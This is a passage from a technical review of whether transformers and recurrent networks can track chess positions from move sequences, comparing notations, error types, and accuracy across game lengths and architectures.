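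These "moves" are plies (single turns by one player), and the training games average about 75 of them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026), a later study that uses the same database and symbols, reports 74.94 moves and 151.93 symbols per game. Two symbols per move, plus one to open the game and one to close it, make 151.88. The remaining 0.05 is consistent with about one promotion letter every 20 games. If a "move" included a turn by each player, it would need at least four symbols.

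The test positions therefore come after roughly 25 to 50 moves by each side. No training game had more than 75 moves by each side, so the filter would have removed the Belgrade game.

### Asking about the board with one symbol

A language model gives a probability to every symbol that could come next. In source–target notation, an experimenter can use this to test the model's record of the board without adding anything to the model. After the moves of the earlier example, e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, one more symbol is enough, and f1 is only one of the choices:

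| Prompt | What the model has to supply | Legal answers |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | where the piece on f1 goes | e2, d3, c4, b5, a6 |
| f3 | where the piece on f3 goes | d2, g1, h4, g5, e5 |
| B | the square of a bishop that can move | f1, c1 |
| N | the square of a knight that can move | f3, b1 |

In this game White then played f1b5. The prompts f1 and B concern the piece that moved, while f3 and N concern another piece that could have moved. The experimenters left pawns out of the test because their moves are so limited.

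They took the model's most probable next symbol as its answer. Legal-move accuracy is the share of these answers that are legal in the true position. For prompts that name a source square, the results in per cent were:

| Training games | Legal, for the piece that moved | Legal, for another piece | Same square as in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 65.5 | 26.7 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 | 85.8 | 42.2 |
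| 200,000 | 97.7 | 91.9 | 52.0 |

With 1,000 positions, chance could shift the 97.7 figure by about one percentage point either way, which is small compared with the gains from more training games. The last column depends on chess skill as well as tracking. Someone who knew the position and picked a legal square at random would choose the square actually played 19.6 per cent of the time, since a piece has about five legal squares on average.

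Accuracy is lower for the other piece, and Toshniwal suggests two reasons. The model was trained only on moves that players chose for a purpose, and the other piece may have no sensible move. Kings also make up 32 per cent of these prompts, compared with 13 per cent of the prompts for the piece that moved, and a king can easily step into check.

These scores overstate how well the model could judge a move that someone else proposes, because the model only has to name one legal square and can pick an obvious one. Toshniwal and colleagues also report a stricter measure. If a piece has five legal squares, they take the model's five most probable answers and count how many are legal. With 200,000 training games, an average of 85.6 per cent were legal for the piece that moved and 83.8 per cent for another piece.

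Even this doesn't measure how often the model would correctly judge whether a single move, such as a8b7, is legal. A model trained on good games gives low probabilities to both bad and illegal moves, and Balogh and Jelasity point out that this kind of training doesn't let it tell them apart.

### Random letters and constant letters

The prompts B and N work only if the training games include piece letters. Toshniwal and colleagues inserted the moving piece's letter before randomly chosen plies, a method they call "randomly annotated piece type". A game might begin e2e4 Pe7e5 g1f3. They tried several rates and chose 25 per cent for the two smaller training sets and 15 per cent for the largest. The test games had no piece letters, except for the prompt itself when it was B or N.

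In a second variant, every ply has its letter in both training and testing. This is annotated notation.

Including piece letters in every move makes the test itself easier, while including them at random during training changes only what the model learns. Whenever a letter appears in training, the next symbol is the square of a piece of that kind, which directly trains the model to locate pieces.

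After training on 15,000 games with random letters, the model answered 91.3 per cent of letter prompts correctly when the letter named the kind of piece that moved next, and 89.3 per cent when it named another kind. With 200,000 games, it reached 100.0 and 99.6 per cent. On the stricter measure, which requires it to find both knights if both can move, it scored 100.0 and 99.5 per cent.

This is the study's most direct evidence that a transformer can identify pieces from moves written only as squares, because a model has to distinguish the queen from the rooks to answer the prompt Q after such a list.

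Random letters also helped with the prompts that name a source square, but mainly when there were few training games. With 15,000 games, random letters raised legal-move accuracy for the piece that moved from 74.0 to 88.4 per cent, and constant letters raised it to 87.0. With 50,000 games, random letters raised it from 92.9 to 94.9. With 200,000, accuracy was 97.7 without letters, 97.0 with random letters and 98.2 with constant ones, differences small enough to be chance.

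Balogh and Jelasity tried another way to teach the position, training some models with an extra output that predicted the contents of all 64 squares. After 500,000 Millionbase games, this output was correct for 98.8 per cent of squares, but the model still played legal moves only 96.4 per cent of the time, the same as without it. The extra output and the prediction of the next symbol seemed to use nearly independent parts of the model's internal activity. The comparison with random letters is loose, because the letters had also stopped helping by 200,000 games.

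### Which mistakes the letters remove

The overall accuracy doesn't show why a move was illegal. Toshniwal sorts the errors on source-square prompts into four categories:

- **Unreachable:** no kind of piece could make the move. Every model made fewer than five of these errors.
- **Wrong piece:** some kind of piece could make the move, but not the kind on the source square. If a bishop stands on f1, the answer g1 is an error of this type.
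- **Blocked path:** another piece is in the way, as when a bishop on e4 is supposed to reach b7 past a pawn on c6.
- **King in check:** the move leaves the player's own king under attack.

Here are the counts for the piece that moved, out of 1,000 prompts, without the few unreachable squares:

| Training games | Letters | Wrong piece | Blocked path | King in check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | none | 168 | 48 | 40 |
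| 15,000 | random | 20 | 58 | 38 |
| 15,000 | constant | 1 | 99 | 29 |
| 50,000 | none | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 50,000 | random | 3 | 30 | 18 |
| 50,000 | constant | 0 | 36 | 17 |
| 200,000 | none | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 200,000 | random | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| 200,000 | constant | 0 | 13 | 5 |

These counts help test the two descriptions of the task, composing permutations and looking up the last move on each square. If the main difficulty is following a piece through its move chain, most errors without letters should be wrong-piece errors, and letters should fix them. Both happened with 15,000 training games. About two thirds of the errors without letters were wrong-piece errors, and constant letters reduced these from 168 to 1.

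But including the piece letter in every move may have made this part of the test trivial. In annotated notation, the letter comes directly before the source square, so a prompt in that format would be Bf1. The model wouldn't have to work out which piece is on f1, because the prompt already includes the B for bishop.

The drop from 168 to 20 with random letters is more informative, because it shows that a twelve-layer network can identify most of the pieces that the first model got wrong. Both models had twelve layers, trained on the same 15,000 games and read the same bare squares in the test. The first model's errors therefore came from what it had learned, not from having too few layers.

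More training games had much the same effect as random letters. Without any letters, wrong-piece errors fell from 168 to 16 and then to 1 as the number of training games grew. So on human games of this length, a transformer can learn from examples to identify the moving piece from bare squares, and composition was not what limited it.

At the largest size, 22 of the 23 remaining errors were blocked paths and kings in check. Blocked paths don't depend on long move chains. To tell whether a square is occupied, a reader needs only the last ply that names it, even when moves are written only as squares, except after castling or en passant. Piece letters add no information about occupancy, and they didn't reduce these errors. With 15,000 games, the count rose from 48 to 58 with random letters and 99 with constant ones. Part of the rise may come from how errors are categorised. A model that stops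 mistaking a bishop for a rook avoids a wrong-piece error, but it can still run the bishop into a pawn, which counts as a blocked path.

Toshniwal suspects that the models partly imitate the legal moves in their training games instead of learning a general rule for blocked paths and the king's safety. The results for other movable pieces fit this idea. For those pieces, the model trained on 200,000 games without letters made 4 wrong-piece errors, 26 blocked-path errors and 49 king-in-check errors. Constant letters reduced blocked-path errors to 13 and king-in-check errors to 31.

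The wrong-piece category misses some confusions between a rook and a queen, on which the hardness proof depends. If a model mistakes a queen for a rook and moves it along an open file, the move is still legal. If it mistakes a rook for a queen, the error appears only when the predicted move is diagonal. The letter prompts test this confusion better, since a model that points to a rook when asked for the queen is wrong. The nearly perfect scores on those prompts suggest that the confusion was rare in these games.

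### Less attention to earlier moves

Toshniwal and colleagues also compared GPT-2 with networks that have less direct access to the whole game. In one version of GPT-2, attention reaches back only 50 symbols, or about 25 plies. Two other transformers, Reformer and Performer, save computation by approximating attention. Reformer compares only symbols that a quick sorting step has grouped together, and Performer estimates the attention weights with random numbers. The LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, has no attention.

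Legal-move accuracy for the piece that moved, in per cent, was:

| Network | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with full attention | 74.0 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| GPT-2 with a 50-symbol window | 69.5 | 86.0 | 95.8 |
| Reformer | 71.0 | 86.4 | 88.0 |
| Performer | 65.4 | 89.2 | 95.8 |
| LSTM | 60.2 | 73.8 | 93.4 |

Full attention gave the best result at every training-set size. For 200,000 games, Toshniwal and colleagues report identical results for the 50-symbol window and Performer on all five measures. Performer's error counts match those results, so the window's row in the table may be a copying mistake. The window's losses of 4.5 and 6.9 points at the smaller sizes are more reliable evidence that it hurts performance.

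The window also still lets information from the opening reach later positions if the limit applies separately in each layer, because each layer can carry it further forward. Twelve layers could carry it several hundred symbols, and the longest test position comes after only about 200. The result therefore shows that direct access to old plies is useful, but not that it is necessary.

Performer's errors show more clearly what attention contributes. At the three training sizes, Performer made 235, 41 and 8 wrong-piece errors, while GPT-2 made 168, 16 and 1. Toshniwal suggests that approximate attention may miss the earlier plies that reveal which piece stands on a square. One would expect such errors if the model works by looking up those plies.

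The LSTM may have scored low because it had too few games to learn from. A single recurrent layer was enough to compose rearrangements in the experiments by Merrill and colleagues, but a network that can represent a method may still need many examples to learn it. The LSTM's score rose by almost 20 points when the training set grew from 50,000 to 200,000 games. The model was also smaller, with 24 to 32 million parameters, and newer recurrent models beat a transformer at small sizes in the experiments by Walker and Lyons. Reformer's 88.0 per cent probably reflects a training problem, since its training loss began to rise after a couple of passes through the largest set.

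Adding layers did not consistently help GPT-2 on these games, as it should have if depth had been the limit. With 200,000 training games, versions with 12, 16 and 24 layers reached 97.7, 97.5 and 98.2 per cent. With 15,000 games, the scores fell as the models got larger, from 74.0 to 72.3 to 67.8 per cent. For another movable piece, the two deeper versions gained almost three points with the largest training set, but the 24-layer model was also wider, so some of its gain may not have come from depth.

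### What human games leave untested

The simple program in the previous section, which looks back over at most four moves of each piece, would probably also do well on these test positions. Toshniwal and colleagues didn't include any positions designed to defeat such a method.

Their games are also too short for a hard test, because 100 plies have room for only eight swaps of a rook and a queen. By the formula Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their own experiments, a twelve-layer transformer can learn to follow about 55 rearrangements of five objects. Even a perfect score on 100-ply shuffles would be weak evidence that a model could track a game with several hundred swaps.

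Most legal positions look unlike any that players reach, so human games also leave out a difficulty unrelated to long chains. Balogh and Jelasity trained models of the same design and size as the twelve-layer GPT-2 and had them play Black against opponents that always made legal moves. A model failed the test if it made an illegal move or declared the game over too early.

The model trained on 500,000 Millionbase games made legal moves 96.4 per cent of the time on unseen games from the database. Against an opponent that moved at random, it failed in 82 per cent of games. Some failures were likely because a small error rate per move adds up over a game. Against a stronger opponent, which looked for moves likely to provoke an illegal reply, the model failed in nearly every game.

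A model trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess seemed much more reliable, with 99.85 per cent legal moves on unseen games. When play began from openings in its training data, it failed in 11 per cent of games against the random opponent and about 39 per cent against the stronger one. Balogh and Jelasity then replaced those openings with random legal moves:

| Random plies at the start | Failures against random moves | Failures against the stronger opponent |
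|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 67% |
| 40 | 36% | 79% |
| 60 | 50% | 86% |

The rules were the same in all these games and only the positions were less familiar, so the near-perfect score on human games depended partly on positions like those in the training data. The random plies aren't shuffles of a rook and queens, so these failures aren't evidence that the models can't compose permutations. Across all the models in the study, the most common errors included choosing a piece that couldn't move, for instance because it was blocked, and breaking a rule, such as by jumping over another piece. These errors resemble the blocked-path and king-in-check errors that remained in the earlier study after wrong-piece errors had almost disappeared.

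The length of the training games matters too. Balogh and Jelasity also left out games of more than 150 plies, and many of their models suddenly became extremely unreliable after that point. The effect was strongest in models trained on large datasets to give equal probability to every legal option. GPT-2 learns a separate code for each place in the text, so a likely cause is that the codes for later places were never trained. Models based on LLaMA, a newer design that handles places in the text differently, could still predict some legal moves after ply 150, though they too were biased towards that length. A GPT-2 model trained only on games of up to 150 plies could therefore fail after 300 plies even if every piece were easy to identify.

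## Models trained on standard game notation

Many people who train language models on chess use standard notation because chess websites offer well over a billion games in it. This notation usually leaves out the square a piece came from. The experiments below measure how often a model makes legal moves after reading games written this way. They don't test a theorem, because nobody has shown whether recovering the position from standard notation can require composing permutations.

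### GPT-2 and the first illegal move

In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) took a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, pretrained on web text, and trained it further on more than two million chess games. They then had it generate new games. They reported that about 10 per cent of its moves were illegal and that it played better early in a game than later.

One of their sample games follows a well-known opening, the Najdorf Sicilian, for 16 plies. The next move, Rxe6+, is illegal because White's rooks are on a1 and f1 and neither can reach e6, though White's bishop on c4 could have captured there. Nine moves later the text contains axa4+, an impossible move in which a pawn captures on its own file.

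If one ply in ten were illegal and the errors were independent, fewer than 2 per cent of games would reach 40 plies without an illegal move. But Noever and colleagues also write that only 2 to 8 per cent of the generated games failed, because of either unusable text or illegal moves. These figures are hard to reconcile unless their screening missed many errors.

In *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess*, Stöckl (2021) trained three sizes of GPT-2 on about 100,000, 577,000 and 2.16 million Lichess games. Each model then generated moves for both sides, sampled at random from its most likely continuations, and Stöckl counted the legal moves before the first illegal one.

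The games started from familiar openings, from positions ten moves into real games that were not in the training data, or from positions reached by ten random moves. After random moves, the models produced only a few legal moves on average. More training games helped in all three tests, but model size made little difference.

Models trained on the fewest games improved fastest on the usual language-model measures of move prediction, yet they made illegal moves sooner. They may have been memorising their small training set.

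Stöckl also examined a position from the 1956 game known as the Game of the Century. A piece had just been captured on the d-file, and the model favoured recapturing there with a rook or queen, but no such move was legal. Recapturing is such a common reply that a model can often predict it from the last move alone, without tracking where its pieces are.

### Sixteen million games, one character at a time

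In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained much smaller networks from scratch on 16 million Lichess games. The networks read text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time, so they also had to learn how to spell moves. An eight-layer network with 25 million parameters made legal moves 99.6 per cent of the time, and a 16-layer network with 50 million parameters reached 99.8 per cent.

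Karvonen also took 5,000 positions and sampled five moves in each from the larger network's probabilities. Of these, 99.9 per cent were legal, so the network gave illegal moves very little probability in those positions. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one no longer matched any game in the training data by the 20th ply, so the network wasn't just repeating games from memory.

The model didn't need human games to learn this. Karvonen's blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024) reports a rate of 99.7 per cent for a 16-layer network trained on games in which the chess engine Stockfish played White.

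In *Chessformer*, a student thesis at KTH in Stockholm, Malmborg and Östlund repeated the experiment with networks of the same depth and width but represented each written move as a single symbol. The table compares their results with Karvonen's and with those of the source–target model that Balogh and Jelasity trained on 16 million Lichess games.

| Study | One symbol stands for | Layers | Legal moves |
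|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen | a character in standard notation | 8 | 99.6% |
| Karvonen | a character in standard notation | 16 | 99.8% |
| Malmborg and Östlund | a move in standard notation | 8 | 98.7% |
| Malmborg and Östlund | a move in standard notation | 16 | 99.2% |
| Balogh and Jelasity | a square | 12 | 99.85% |

These figures don't show that either notation is easier. The two 16-layer networks differ by 0.6 points even though they use the same notation, while Karvonen's larger network and the source–target model differ by only 0.05 points. The studies also trained their models differently and tested them on different positions, and the source–target model is larger.

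Writing a legal move also requires slightly different information in each notation. To write Nf3, a model has to determine that a knight can reach f3, but it has to identify the knight's starting square only if another knight can get there too. To write g1f3, it always has to identify the starting square.

### Games that begin with random moves

Karvonen also had both networks play 5,000 games against Stockfish at its lowest level from the usual starting position, and 5,000 more after 20 random moves. A win counted as one point and a draw as half. With the random opening moves, the 16-layer network's score fell from 69.6 to 16.7 per cent, and the eight-layer network's from 49.6 to 15.7 per cent.

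Karvonen doesn't report how many moves were legal in the games with random openings. The networks may have played worse because they lost track of the pieces, but they may also have been predicting the moves of weak players. They were trained to predict players' next moves, and 20 random moves make the players look like beginners. A classifier using the larger network's internal activity labelled 99.4 per cent of such games as played by weak players.

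To test this explanation, Karvonen shifted the internal activity towards its average in games between strong players. After random openings, this raised the larger network's score from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent, recovering about half of the loss. The rest could come from errors in tracking the board or from a poor choice of moves in unusual positions.

The networks also can't process very long games in full. Karvonen's accept up to 1,023 characters, enough for about 184 plies. They can continue past that point if the experimenter cuts off the start of the game, but the input then lacks some of the moves that led to the position. The limit is about 170 plies for Malmborg and Östlund's models and roughly 130 for Stöckl's. These results therefore don't show how a model would handle the full record of a 300-ply game.

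### ChessGPT and two ways of writing the same game

In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained an existing 2.8-billion-parameter language model on chess games, puzzles, books, blogs and forum posts. Most of the games were in standard notation. They added 1.9 million synthetic examples of tasks such as listing legal moves and converting a move list to FEN, so the training data included the kind of task they later tested the model on.

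One test used starting-square prompts like those in the previous section. In another, the model had to write the FEN for a game, which Feng and colleagues gave it once in each notation. The results for the base model, before they trained it for conversation, were:

| Test | Short games | Medium games | Long games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal target square, real games | 99.5% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| Legal target square, synthetic games | 94.2% | 94.6% | 92.8% |
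| FEN from source–target notation | 95.1% | 89.9% | 85.7% |
| FEN from standard notation | 96.7% | 94.8% | 95.4% |

The last two rows give the similarity between the model's FEN and the correct one, not the share of positions it got completely right. Feng and colleagues calculated the similarity from the number of characters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. In the 62-character FEN from the first section, replacing a queen with a rook changes one character and still gives a similarity of 98.4 per cent. The score therefore hardly penalises this confusion, which the hardness proof depends on.

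With standard notation, the base model's score was 1.6 points higher for short games and 9.7 points higher for long ones. One would expect this pattern if piece letters save a reader from following long move chains. But the model had also seen far more standard notation in training, and the version trained for conversation doesn't show the same trend. Its scores for long games differed by only 1.3 points (81.4 and 82.7 per cent).

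### Games built to provoke an illegal move

The stronger opponent in Balogh and Jelasity's tests searches for a model's weaknesses. Their models use source–target notation. Nobody seems to have tried the same search on a model trained on standard notation, but it should work there too, because it requires only the rules of chess and the model's probabilities.

For each of its legal moves, this opponent finds the illegal reply to which the model would give the highest probability. It then plays the move for which that probability is greatest.

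Playing unusual moves is less effective at making a model fail. Balogh and Jelasity also tested a method from Vafa and colleagues, in which White always plays the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The model trained on Lichess games failed in only about 6 or 7 per cent of these games, a lower rate than against random moves.

The amount and kind of training data made a large difference. These are the failure rates for models trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next symbol. Each game began with an opening from the model's own training data:

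| Training games | Failures against random moves | Failures against the search |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 2 million random games | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 10 million random games | 67% | 97% |
| 500,000 games from Millionbase | 82% | nearly 100% |
| 16 million Lichess games | 11% | 39% |

Training on more games helped, at least against random moves. Earlier studies had found that models learn the rules better from random games than from games played to win, but here the model trained on human games did much better. Balogh and Jelasity suspect this is partly because that model concentrates its probability on a few good moves, which keep the game in familiar positions. As described above, it failed far more often when random openings led to unfamiliar positions.

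Among models trained on random games, those trained to give every legal option equal probability made errors less often than ordinarily trained models during much of the game. But they broke down after ply 150, so their failure rates over whole games were higher. With 10 million random training games, their failure rate against random moves was 87 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for ordinary training.

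The failure rate also depends on how the model chooses its moves. When the Lichess model picked at random from its four most probable continuations at each step, instead of always taking the most probable one, the search made it fail in 65 per cent of games.

When the Lichess model played against itself, with White making the legal move that the model rated most likely, it failed in 29 per cent of games, far more than against random moves. This may be because a random player loses quickly, while two equal players reach long endings, where the model is less reliable.

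### Comparing the notations directly

No study appears to have trained the same network on the same games separately in standard and source–target notation. Toshniwal and colleagues came closest by training matched models with and without piece letters, but they added the letters to the source and target squares, which produced annotated source–target notation rather than standard notation.

Comparisons that start from a general language model have a different problem, because the model may already have seen standard notation more often than the alternative. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), two such models learned to choose moves much better in standard notation than in source–target notation, though they received each position as a FEN and didn't have to track the board. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) also mentions fewer illegal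 moves with standard notation. Both papers suggest that the difference comes from the models' original training text, which contained more standard notation.

Maag and Schmid (2023), in *Language Models Explore the Linguistics of Chess*, trained matched models from scratch on Connect 4 rather than chess. In Connect 4, players drop discs into the columns of an upright grid. A short notation gave only the column, and a longer one also gave the row where the disc landed. After five passes through 10,000 games, the model trained on the short notation made legal moves 90 per cent of the time, and the one trained on the longer notation 54 per cent. With a million games, both reached 100 per cent.

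The longer notation gives the reader more information, but the model also has to write more. With the short notation, any column that isn't full is a legal answer, while with the longer one the model must also get the row right. Maag and Schmid trained their chess models only on annotated notation because they had at first measured an advantage for the longer notation, but the advantage disappeared when they repeated the measurement.

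For a fair comparison in chess, an experimenter could train one network on shuffles in each notation and ask both whether the same move is legal after longer and longer games. In the shuffle with a rook and four queens, the move could again be a8b7. In standard notation this move is always Qab7, because at least one other queen can also reach b7. Only the network reading source–target notation would have to combine all the swaps.

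## Four architectures trained to output the full position

The models in the last two sections learned to predict moves, so an illegal move could mean that a model had lost track of a piece or misjudged what the piece could do. Walker and Lyons separated these two errors by training networks to output the position. After every ply, the network must give all 75 labels, including the contents of each square and the two move counters. Exact-state accuracy is the share of positions in a game for which all 75 labels are right, so one wrong square or counter counts as a failure.

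### The training games and the three tests

The moves are in source–target notation, with one symbol per ply. During training, the network reads only the moves, and the experimenters compare its output with the true position after each move. This gives the network much more direct feedback than predicting moves would.

The training data consist of about 9.95 million games that people played on Lichess in March 2025, which contain 680 million positions. Walker and Lyons tested the networks on three sets of 10,000 games:

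| Test set | Average length | Positions to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Human games from April 2025 | 69 plies | 699,713 |
| Random games cut to human lengths | 69 plies | 699,713 |
| Full random games | 328 plies | 3,290,303 |

In the random games, a program picks each ply uniformly at random from the legal moves until the game ends or a player could claim a draw. For the shorter random set, Walker and Lyons cut each of the same 10,000 games to the length of a different human game. The two random sets therefore begin with the same moves, and any difference in accuracy between them comes from the later plies.

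Every written move in the random games also occurs in the training games, but the sequences and positions are unfamiliar. In the human test games, 17 per cent of positions were reached by exactly the same moves that began some training game, compared with 1.2 per cent in the full random games.

### How the networks update what they remember

A transformer keeps a record for every ply it has read, and each layer can draw on all of them. The other three networks are recurrent. They compress the game into a memory of fixed size and update it after each ply:

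new memory = A × old memory + b

The memory is a list or table of numbers, b is what the ply adds, and the matrix A determines how the old contents change. Both A and b depend on the ply. Two consecutive updates combine into one of the same form, so a computer can combine updates in pairs, as in the balanced tree, instead of processing the game one ply at a time. This makes such networks fast to train. The networks differ mainly in which matrices A they allow.

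**Mamba-2** has the most restricted memory update of the four. Within each part of the memory, A is a single number between 0 and 1, so all the old contents fade at the same rate. This is enough for a last-write lookup, because a ply can fade the old value to nothing and write a new one. But fading alone can't represent a series of swaps, because the result of two swaps can depend on their order, while fading by a half and then by a fifth gives the same result in the reverse order.

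**Mamba-3** (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) also rotates the memory. It groups the numbers in pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns it by an angle that depends on the current symbol. A half turn for every flip of a light switch tracks whether the light is on, which Mamba-2 can't do over long sequences. However, two rotations about the same point also give the same result in either order. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* that, with updates of this kind and numbers of limited precision, one layer can track a group only if the order of its operations doesn't matter. More layers extend this to solvable groups, but no number of layers is enough for the rearrangements of five objects. Unlike the limit on transformers, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

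**Gated DeltaNet**, from Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, treats the memory as a table S of values stored under keys. Its update is

S_new = α S_old (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ,

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is the key, v is the new value, α sets how much of the whole table survives and β sets how much of the value under k to replace. With α and β both equal to 1, the update erases what was stored under k and writes v. If the keys are squares and the values are pieces, this is the last-write rule. With bare squares, though, the ply doesn't show which piece to write.

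Letting β go up to 2 helps with this. Suppose a table holds one value for a8 and another for c8, and the key is k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 2, the matrix I − β k kᵀ becomes

`0 1`
`1 0`

and the two values change places, whatever they were. A ply that moves a piece to an empty square does the same thing, since it exchanges the piece with the empty square. None of the plies in the shuffle with the rook and four queens is a capture, so in principle one layer could follow the rook through all of them. With β no larger than 1, no single update can swap two values.

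Researchers describe the larger range as allowing negative eigenvalues, because the update can then multiply one direction in the memory by a negative number. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) tested it in DeltaNet, an earlier version without the fading factor α. One layer with the larger range learned to track five objects through a list of swaps. With the smaller range, even five layers stayed accurate only slightly beyond the training length. When each item in the list could be any rearrangement of the five objects, which can take up to four swaps, every network failed on whole lists of fewer than 30 items.

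**Block-diagonal SLiCE** divides the memory into small blocks, here of eight numbers each. Each ply multiplies every block by its own eight-by-eight matrix, which can mix the block's numbers in any way, including swapping them. *Structured Linear CDEs* (Walker, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one layer was enough to compose rearrangements from A5. It also proves that if the blocks grow with the memory, this update can approximate the same functions as one that mixes the entire memory, with less computation.

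*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places transformers and Mamba within the complexity class TC0, while updates like DeltaNet's can solve problems that are complete for PNC1. PNC1 contains NC1, and its circuits add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. If recovering the position in these tests required composing long sequences of rearrangements, Gated DeltaNet and SLiCE should have a clear advantage over both Mamba-3 and the transformer.

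### Accuracy by size

Walker and Lyons trained each network in four sizes, with one, two, four and six layers. The larger versions are also wider, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. They have roughly 3, 8, 18 and 40 million parameters. The table gives exact-state accuracy in per cent:

| Test | Layers | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
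| Human games | 1 | 26.7 | 41.2 | 52.0 | 49.5 |
| | 2 | 74.4 | 96.6 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| | 4 | 99.86 | 99.85 | 99.94 | 99.93 |
| | 6 | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.99 | 99.96 |
| Random, human lengths | 1 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 26.5 | 23.7 |
| | 2 | 39.1 | 74.7 | 81.6 | 88.4 |
| | 4 | 92.5 | 94.4 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| | 6 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| Full random | 1 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| | 2 | 8.6 | 33.2 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
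| | 4 | 59.5 | 70.9 | 68.8 | 56.9 |
| | 6 | 72.9 | 73.5 | 81.1 | 61.2 |

The small transformers do worst on all three tests. One would expect this if they follow move chains by lookup, since each step back along a chain may take another layer. A recurrent network, by contrast, can update its memory after every ply.

On human games the differences almost disappear at four layers. The six-layer networks still reach at least 99.93 per cent on positions that appear in no training game, so memorised positions don't explain this. A six-layer transformer can evidently recover nearly every position in such games from bare squares.

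The task is harder with random moves than with human games of the same lengths. The six-layer transformer gets about 4 positions in 10,000 wrong in human games and 262 in random ones. It gets every position right in 99.6 per cent of the human games and 76.6 per cent of the random ones. Mamba-3, the best of the four, does so in 99.8 and 89.4 per cent respectively. Since the symbols and lengths are the same, the networks must have relied partly on what human games look like.

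The ranking of the networks is less certain than the table suggests. Walker and Lyons report 95 per cent confidence intervals, which don't overlap at any size on the random games of human length. But the intervals cover only the choice of test games, and retraining the same network or changing the training settings could also change the result. They chose the settings using 1,728 short training runs, but training the largest SLiCE in full became unstable with the settings that had looked best, so they used the second-best. This may be why SLiCE falls behind the transformer at six layers.

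### Removing the richer updates

Walker and Lyons also trained a simpler version of each recurrent network. SLiCE got blocks of a single number, which can grow or shrink but not mix with others. Mamba-2 took the place of Mamba-3, and in Gated DeltaNet, β could go only up to 1. The table shows how many percentage points the richer version gained on random games of human length:

| Richer update | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 6 layers |
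|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiCE with blocks of eight | +9.6 | +22.2 | +7.5 | +5.3 |
| Mamba-3 instead of Mamba-2 | +3.4 | +13.2 | +3.3 | +3.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 | +1.15 | +8.05 | +2.00 | −0.15 |

For SLiCE and Mamba, the richer version scores higher at every size, but it also has more parameters. Parameter count can't fully explain the gain for SLiCE, because the four-layer network with blocks of eight reaches 94.4 per cent with 18.6 million parameters, while the six-layer network with single numbers reaches 91.3 per cent with 27.2 million. Mamba-3 differs from Mamba-2 in several ways besides rotation, so its gain doesn't show how much the rotations contribute.

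The Gated DeltaNet comparison is the cleanest, since both versions have exactly the same number of parameters, and it is the one where the result reverses. At six layers, the simpler version is more accurate by 0.15 percentage points, or 15 positions in every 10,000. The choice of test games doesn't explain the difference, because the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.25 points, but another training run might undo such a small gap. It matters more that the richer update no longer has an advantage, which suggests that a six-layer network doesn't need to swap two values in one step to track these games.

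On the full random games, the gaps for the other two pairs are much larger. Six-layer SLiCE drops from 73.5 to 39.1 per cent without its blocks, and Mamba-2 reaches 50.0 per cent, compared with 81.1 for Mamba-3. Part of SLiCE's drop may be numerical, since the version without blocks produces enormous errors on some long games. Both versions of Gated DeltaNet reach 61.2 per cent.

### The collapse in long games

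The averages for the full random games combine near-perfect accuracy at the start with almost none at the end. For the six-layer networks, exact-state accuracy in per cent at different points in the game was:

| Plies | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| 80–100 | 89.8 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 95.1 |
| 160–180 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 89.0 | 86.8 |
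| 240–260 | 72.8 | 82.0 | 88.3 | 13.2 |
| 320–340 | 37.6 | 34.5 | 46.4 | 1.3 |
| 400–420 | 0.04 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 0.00 |
| 500–520 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At plies 400 to 420, the transformer gets the whole position right at 4 points in 10,000, but 96.0 per cent of its individual labels are correct. The other three networks get between 97.3 and 98.4 per cent of labels correct. Out of 75 labels, the transformer gets about three wrong on average and Mamba-3 just over one.

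A few wrong labels could mean that the network has lost track of a piece, or that it has given the wrong move number, which doesn't affect where the pieces are. The network outputs each of the two counters (the current move, and the plies since the last pawn move or capture) as two bytes, and it chooses each byte from 256 labels. Nothing in the output layer connects the label for 205 with the label for 204, so if hardly any training game reaches move 205, the network has had almost no chance to learn when to use that label.

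The training games average 67 plies, or about 34 moves by each side. A game reaches move 201 at ply 400 and move 256 at ply 510, when the high byte of the move number changes from 0 to 1 for the first time. Very few human games last that long, so it isn't surprising that every network scores zero between plies 500 and 520.

### Lost pieces and unfamiliar numbers

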